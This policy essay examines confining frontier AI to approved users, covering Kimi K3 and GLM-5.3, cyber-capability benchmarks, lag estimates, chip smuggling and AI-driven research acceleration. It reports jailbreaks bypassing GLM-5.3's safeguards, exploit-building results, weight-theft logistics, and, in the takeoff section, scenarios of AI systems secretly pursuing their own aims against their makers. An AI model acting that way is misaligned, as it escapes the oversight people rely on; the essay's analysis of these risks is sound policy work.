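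The government still had a part in access decisions in November, when it was helping to review applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. By then the Commerce Department's testing centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That would give a developer awaiting test results reason to wonder whether engineers or the president's staff had the final say.

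## Kimi K3 and how fast restricted abilities appear elsewhere

On 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to give away the model's weights. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable, which the US government had forced offline a month earlier. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), so nobody, including Moonshot, can now withdraw the model.

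### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, concedes that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap was small in programming. On the nine coding tests in Moonshot's model card, copied on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, K3 beat Fable on three and Sol on seven. K3 did worse at operating a computer through its screen and at the hardest science questions.

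| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Long programming projects (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Very hard exam questions, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

These scores probably understate what Anthropic's model can do, because Fable's filters sent 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks to a weaker model, according to a footnote in the card. K3 had therefore come closer to the version of Fable the public could buy than to the version Mythos users had.

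Independent testers also put K3 near the top. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, rated it 1668 for professional office tasks, against 1760 for Fable. On the usual Elo scale, a 92-point gap means judges would prefer K3's work to Fable's about 37% of the time. On longer office projects, K3 came second only to Fable but took about two and a half times as long per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

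### The gap in hacking, and how it narrowed

K3 was much weaker at the skill that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights. In one test, they gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

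The two institutes also told each model to break into a simulated company network, an attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never hindered it. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

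Four weeks after K3's launch, another Chinese developer closed much of this gap. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai used the time to evaluate the model's safety with vetted security partners. Z.ai therefore had a small access list of its own until it published the weights on 28 August.

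Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test with the Chrome flaws (figures reproduced in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 24.4% about two months earlier. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on the same test. Z.ai's and CAISI's scores are not strictly comparable, since CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, three points less than Z.ai did.

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), writing that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous, but Z.ai's own figures support Anthropic's central claim.

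Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from 28 August, 143 days later. In June, Anthropic had forecast that other developers would take 6 to 12 months to catch up. Z.ai came close less than three months after that forecast, at least in building exploits. GLM-5.3 was still well behind on more complex attacks. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, a record for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

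### How to measure a lag

Researchers usually calculate a lag by looking backwards. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date D and scores S on some index. They look for the earliest date, T, on which any closed model had scored at least S, and subtract:

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to GLM-5.2. The model came out in June 2026 with a score of 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then Fable already scored 60. The formula does not show how long an open model will take to reach 60, which is what someone trying to confine Fable would want to know.

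Published estimates for 2026 range from about four months to eight:

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
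| Epoch AI, September | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, tested in April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |

Most of the figures here from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, come from *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings. The British figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The estimate for DeepSeek comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

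Some of the disagreement comes from tests that are too easy or already public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of mathematics problems and Mythos Preview 99.5%, so the test could hardly separate them. On a public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. The gap was much wider, 41.7% to 60.7%, on an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's answers may end up in the training data.

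Longer tasks also tend to widen the gap because errors accumulate. A model that completes each step of an attack 99% of the time will get through 32 steps about 72% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed only 19% of the time. This is a simplification because the steps in AISI's network attack vary in difficulty, but it helps explain why the same model can be four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a whole attack. AISI regards the whole-attack figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of whole attacks.

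The estimates of GLM-5.3's hacking ability are harder to reconcile. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of about January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic thinks GLM-5.3 has similar abilities to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index combines several tests, while Anthropic concentrated on building exploits, where GLM-5.3 had improved most. A criminal who already knows of a flaw mainly needs help building an exploit, but breaking into a large company takes more of the other skills.

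It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the lag in general ability widened slightly over roughly the same period. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, some of which are closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. All these measurements start from the release of a closed model, so they leave out any time when only the developer's staff could use it.

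### Independent work and distillation

The strongest evidence that Moonshot developed K3 independently is its engineering, which includes design changes that a company only copying other models' answers would not have needed to invent. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot published the design, including two new methods for moving information through the model. It estimates that these and other changes made K3 about two and a half times as efficient to scale up as its previous generation.

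But Moonshot could have done both. Anthropic had accused it, along with DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's uneven results. American developers block most requests for exploits, and a model cannot learn from blocked answers. On this theory, restricting the hacking abilities of Claude or GPT also keeps those abilities out of models trained on their answers.

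GLM-5.3 makes this less reassuring. In two months, Z.ai more than doubled the model's score for building exploits, while only vetted users could get unrestricted help with exploits from the best American models. Z.ai may have used answers from weaker models or from users on the access lists, but the simpler explanation is that it trained the skill on its own.

During the review of its 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek told referees that it had not trained its R1 model on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on web pages, which contain some AI-generated text. The denial concerned only R1, an older model, and does not address the accounts that Anthropic later said it had traced.

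Anthropic sells Fable widely but not in China, yet Moonshot's documents show that a Chinese developer could get answers from it. The model card includes Fable's results on Moonshot's own 80-task coding test, and the launch announcement credits a third party with running Fable for a different comparison. Testing a competitor's model is ordinary practice and takes far fewer answers than distillation.

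### Stolen weights

Theft would give another country a frontier model without the delay of training one. The stolen file might be about the size of Kimi K3, which Moonshot stores at about four bits per parameter. The full model takes up roughly 1.5 terabytes and would fit on a portable hard drive. A thief could copy it in a little over three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. A developer can make this much harder by limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold the weights.

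RAND knew of at least one leaked frontier model by 2024, but K3 does not look like a copy of a leaked model. A model's weights work only in the architecture they were trained for, and Moonshot designed K3's architecture itself. A thief could still privately use a stolen model's outputs to train a new model, which would leave little trace in the new model's architecture.

Running a frontier model takes a lot of hardware, even if the model is stolen. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, and K3 is almost nine times as large. A home computer couldn't run it, but a criminal group could by renting servers, and a government could easily.

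### Chips and smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed a weaker chip called the H20 to comply with the rules, and Moonshot's model card mentions several tests run on H20s. The launch announcement also mentions the stronger H200 and a chip from another, unnamed supplier. The mention of H200s is not evidence of smuggling, because President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell them to approved Chinese customers.

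The evidence of smuggling is stronger elsewhere. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips.

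Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official told senators the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

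A rough calculation suggests how much even the low estimate of smuggling could matter. Engineers estimate the arithmetic needed to train a model as six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Moonshot has 104 billion active parameters in K3. If it trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the total would be

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations

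An Nvidia H100, one of the restricted chips, can do about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand of them would finish the training run in about 54 days. Smugglers could therefore supply enough chips for one such run but not enough for a whole industry, which also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Krywko points out that publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own chips. Chip controls may thus have given Moonshot another reason to publish the weights, which made K3 more widely available than it would have been through Moonshot's website alone.

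### Customers left off the list

Excluded customers already had a financial reason to look elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that K3 arrived as businesses around the world were questioning the cost of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that K3 had added to a sell-off in technology shares, with the Nasdaq index falling 1.4% in a day.

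American companies have also committed to heavy spending because they expect a very large market. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and includes some items unrelated to AI. These companies sell computing power to AI developers and also build their own models.

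Could a few approved sectors pay for this? If C is the total commitment, s the share that sales of frontier AI have to cover, Y the number of years and N the number of customers, then

annual payment per customer = (C × s) / (Y × N)

If frontier AI has to cover half of the $3 trillion over ten years, that comes to $150 billion a year, excluding interest, profit and most staff costs.

| Customers | Annual payment each |
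|---|---|
| 200 organisations, about the size of Project Glasswing in June | $750 million |
| 10,000 large banks, hospital groups, utilities and manufacturers | $15 million |
| 1 billion individuals | $150 |

If frontier AI had to cover the whole sum in five years, each payment would be four times as large. JPMorganChase, which planned to spend about $18 billion on technology in 2025, could afford $750 million, but the Linux Foundation, another Glasswing partner, could not. Many large companies might pay $15 million, roughly the cost of 100 well-paid employees, if the model did as much work as they do.

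A broad list of sectors could therefore support the spending, but a short one could not do so alone. Developers would also sell weaker models to everyone else. They would face the most competition in that market, because open-weight models are good enough for much of the same work and cost less. The longer a developer confined its best model, the more of its income would depend on products that customers could replace.

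OpenAI's leaders have objected strongly to this competition. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". He and OpenAI have an obvious commercial interest, but the security problem can still be real.

### Is a few months worth having?

If other developers catch up within months, restriction mainly delays the spread of the restricted abilities. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely on resilience instead of nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Resilience here means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whoever has the technology.

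They make two main objections to nonproliferation. It is hard to enforce, because capable models become cheaper to build and criminals ignore licensing rules. It also concentrates AI in a few companies, so a single failure can do more damage. They would put defences where attacks happen. Nothing in a request to a model for a persuasive e-mail shows whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an e-mail provider can still block the fraud. This defence works whether the e-mail was written by an American model, a Chinese one or a person.

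Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, also rejects nonproliferation as a long-term strategy. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) she puts more value on the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare. A buffer needs only a temporary head start, while holding a capability back permanently would require increasingly intrusive control over computing as costs fell.

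Project Glasswing is close to what Toner had in mind. Its partners could find and repair flaws before anyone could download a model with comparable skills. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these repairs are a form of resilience and that the benefit came from giving defenders the tool. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether attackers should have had it at the same time. The delay was clearly useful for flaws that defenders could find and fix within five months.

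The buffer gives less protection when fixes are slow to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an experiment with Firefox, whose developers make security fixes public before they ship the update. GLM-5.3 used the fixes for six releases to build working exploits that needed only one click from a victim, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with this ability can locate a flaw from its published fix and target any user who has not yet updated.

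Defenders can use the same open models. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. He told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*) that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thought this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

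Papadatos's comparison also suggests a limit to Toner's argument. Five months may be enough for a browser maker with automatic updates, but a hospital may keep medical equipment for ten years or more and need the manufacturer's approval to change its software. A short buffer helps such defenders mainly if their suppliers use it. Some biological dangers have no equivalent of a software patch, and a longer buffer would help more with those.

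### What could lengthen the lag

Tighter chip supply would probably slow Chinese developers most in serving customers and running experiments. Moonshot suspended subscriptions, which suggests that computing power already limits it. To tighten supply, the American government would have to catch more smuggling and reconsider legal sales and chip rentals abroad. But stronger controls give Chinese companies more reason to use domestic chips, much as India built the PARAM supercomputer when it could not buy the Cray it wanted. K3 can help them switch, since Moonshot tested it on writing efficient software for the other supplier's chip.

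Better security at American companies would protect against theft and make distillation more expensive. Developers could verify more customers, look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, and store weights on machines that can send out only small amounts of data. These measures would not stop a developer from training its own model, as Z.ai probably did to improve GLM-5.3's hacking.

Only an agreement that included China could directly delay independent development. It would be harder to enforce than the 1984 US-Japan arrangement on supercomputers, because it would have to cover more companies and a product that anyone can copy. A single developer could end the restriction for everyone by publishing its model's weights.

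Z.ai's two-week delay is modest evidence that a Chinese developer will sometimes hold back a dangerous model without an order from the US government. The company gave up little by waiting because customers had no better open model to download. If a six-month delay meant losing those customers to Moonshot, Z.ai would have much less reason to wait unless Moonshot had to wait too.

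## AI research as the approved sector, and the speed of takeoff

AI developers' own staff usually use a new model, often to develop its successor, before customers can, and the published lags leave out this head start. Developers therefore have the most privileged access to frontier AI, and the access lists of 2026 hardly changed that. The order of 12 June briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models, but only because it applied to all foreigners.

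If a rule confining frontier AI to approved sectors ignores developers' internal use of their own models, the public and most businesses lose access to the best model while its developer keeps using it for research. AI research is then an approved sector, and probably the one that matters most for the speed of takeoff. If the rule forbids internal use, hospitals and banks might keep the model, but the developer could not use it to build a better one. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants Congress to pass a ban of this sort.

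### Research inside the companies

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

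In November OpenAI published a second set of measurements, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. Some top researchers spent $23,000 a day on computing for their agents, far more than most outside laboratories could spend on the same model.

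Outsiders seldom learn much about unreleased models, but on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a training measurement from one, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). He warned that AI could greatly speed up development of its successors as early as 2027, and that methods for understanding and monitoring models might not keep up. He wanted AI companies to agree on limits to development.

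### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, did the most detailed outside study of this question. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

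METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

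METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and they found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it cut confidential details that might help its competitors progress faster.

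The published evidence also depends on models that customers did not have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks this reading fails once the unreleased models are included. If he is right, a rule that kept new models inside the company would hide the best sign that progress had sped up.

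Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research work. Developers improve models by using more computing power and by finding better methods. Suppose each had supplied half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total:

1 + 1 = 2 before, and 1 + 3 = 4 afterwards

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a research speed-up of two to three times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, assumes that research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. With experiments unchanged, labour then has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. She settles on roughly ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff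 informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had worked faster. The tools are much better now, but the bias may remain. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and loosely framed questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

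Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The company told investors this autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold.

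### Research judgement and the view from Google

Faster programming would not help much if models chose the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments separately from programming skill. In each of eight research problems, a model or a human expert described experiments in words, and the same AI programmer carried them out on a single chip with a 40-hour limit. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts became the standard for judging the models.

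The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached comparable results 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Models were reaching an expert's answer much sooner, but their progress beyond it was slower. The problems also had quick feedback and clear scores, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this substitution naive, and relying on it would be a mistake until someone repeats the test on messier problems.

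METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Google DeepMind seems to have had a different experience from Anthropic. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

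Yet on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug later systems. Under this broad definition, AI may do a lot of the work while the overall pace stays on its old trend, so both statements can be true. Something may also have changed in the weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu, whose company was launching four new models, may have described them too favorably.

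Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of real work should count for more than tests. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's tests imply that models can handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal records show, and 41 times as long as Google's show. Some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are, and Anthropic's models may be better at research. Still, his comparison is a good reason to expect agents to perform worse on real work than in tests.

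A speed-up at Anthropic is likely, but its size is uncertain and most of the evidence for its cause is secret. The case for a similar speed-up across the industry is weaker.

### From a lag to a lead

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Someone with a model some months old can handle shorter tasks than someone with the newest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that continues, insiders who are a given number of months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of

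lead = 2^(lag / 3.6)

Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks in November. The table uses that figure for insiders and also shows what their lead would be if their horizon doubled every 1.8 months while the lag stayed the same.

| Lag | Insiders' lead | Outsiders' horizon when insiders have 27 hours | Lead if the horizon doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
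| 3 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours | 3.2 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 7 hours | 15 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours | About 100 times |

The measured lags of roughly four to eight months are around the middle row, not counting any time a developer uses a model privately. With a seven-month lag, the insider can give an agent a job of three or four working days, while the outsider's agent can handle only one day's work.

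The last column assumes that outsiders speed up too and stay seven months behind. They might not, especially if a restriction denies them the models that are speeding up the insiders' research. If insiders start seven months ahead and then move twice as fast, while outsiders continue at the old pace, the gap after a year is 19 months of progress at the old pace, and the lead is about 39 times. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because published research, distillation and theft would help outsiders keep up.

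An AI model that can complete tasks ten times longer does not necessarily do ten times as much useful work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mainly self-contained software problems that a computer can score, and that the human completion times come from skilled people new to the project. A developer's own engineers, who already know the code, would often finish sooner. If a model succeeds only half the time, someone also has to check which of its results are correct.

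Increasing AI time horizons by the same multiple can be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every model equally would largely cancel out when calculating the lead.

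The calculation also leaves out the amount of computing power used. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, roughly estimated that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. Insiders can run thousands of agents at once, so they would have a large advantage even with no lag.

### How a shorter customer list changes the pace

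Lost revenue is the main way that confinement could slow a takeoff. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. That revenue pays for computing power, and the prospect of more revenue persuades investors to fund the rest. The link is well supported, but lost revenue would take time to have an effect, because companies have already ordered the chips and data centres for the next year or two. A government that wanted the technology for itself could also replace some of the lost sales.

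In the short run, fewer customers may speed research up. Chips that no longer answer customers' requests can run experiments instead. Take a developer with 100 units of computing power, of which customers use 50, experiments 30 and large training runs 20. If a restriction frees 40 of the customers' units for experiments, these rise from 30 to 70. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments count equally, research then goes about one and a half times as fast:

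√(70 / 30) ≈ 1.5

Suppose an unrestricted competitor triples its computing power for experiments every year, while the restricted developer, with less revenue, can increase its own by only half. The competitor catches up in about 15 months and then pulls far ahead. These figures are invented and probably overstate the effect, because the restricted developer would still sell weaker models, which also need chips. But under most plausible figures, the restricted developer should benefit from the freed chips immediately and suffer from the lost revenue later. A short access list could therefore bring forward a takeoff that is a year away, but would more likely delay one that is five years away.

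A developer that loses users also loses their complaints and corrections. This should slow progress a little, mostly in work that a computer cannot score, where models already do worst, though the evidence for this is thin. For AI research, the developer's own staff are among the most demanding users, and they would still have access.

Outsiders find faults that insiders miss, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable's safeguards and METR did with Anthropic's survey. Each discovery can delay a developer. Fable was offline for 18 days after Amazon's discovery. If fewer outsiders were looking, research might therefore go slightly faster, but the models doing it might have more undiscovered faults. There is good evidence that outside checks find problems, but hardly any on how much they slow a company down.

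A long restriction would also make a takeoff look more sudden to everyone else, whatever its real speed. A developer that releases a new model each time the horizon doubles gives the public a small step every 3.6 months. If it holds everything back for a year and then releases its best model, the public gets a tenfold jump in a day. That day might not be the developer's choice, since someone could steal the model or a competitor could release an open-weight one. Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer" depends on people using the delay to prepare, but most of them cannot prepare for a model they have never seen. Any estimate of the harm from a jump that large is mostly guesswork, though experience with Mythos suggests that even well-informed defenders can find more flaws than they can repair.

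### Takeoff in secret

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, made an early case against leaving internal deployment unregulated. Safety checks tend to come just before a public release, so a company that never releases its best model may never carry them out. The company also has commercial reasons to delay release, since competitors cannot copy a model they have not seen. Apollo's main fear was that a company would use AI systems to automate its research, and that these systems would pursue their own aims with few people able to notice. It also warned that a company could quietly gain great power by automating its research. Apollo wanted companies to extend their safety policies to internal use and share information about that use with governments.

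Companies have since become more open than Apollo might have expected. OpenAI publishes figures on its agents, and Anthropic let METR's staff in for eleven weeks. But both did so voluntarily, and Anthropic decided what the public could read.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses each new model to speed up work on the next. The first model makes algorithmic progress 50% faster during 2026. The second triples the pace in early 2027, and the company keeps that model to itself. Later models speed up research far more, and one of them secretly works against its makers. The public learns of the danger from a leaked memo.

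The scenario is a story and its dates were guesses, but Mowshowitz considers METR's findings several months ahead of its timeline. Cotra's range of two to three for better methods supports that view, since the scenario's figure was only 1.5 for most of 2026. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google are evidence against it.

The usual objection is that thinking is only part of research. Somebody still has to run experiments, and experiments need chips and time. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives a version of this argument for programming. If half of a researcher's work is something other than coding and nothing can replace it, even instant coding can at most double the output. With coding ten times as fast, the gain is

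1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 10) ≈ 1.8

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI researchers work far faster than people, but a shortage of computing power for experiments holds back overall progress. The dispute is over how soon that shortage becomes a severe limit.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's results rule out the strictest version of the objection. Growth in computing power had not accelerated, yet progress had roughly doubled, so labour must have made up for some of the missing experiments. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later. Some methods may also work only at a larger scale, and discovering them would require larger computers. Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it never becomes self-reinforcing.

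A company that keeps its best model entirely to itself has the labour for AI research but will eventually lack the income to buy more chips. If experiments are the bottleneck in that research, the company will need money from customers, wealthy investors or a government. If they are not, it could pull far ahead with the computers it already has, and a restriction that applied only to outsiders would not slow it down.

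### A ban on AI that builds better AI

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

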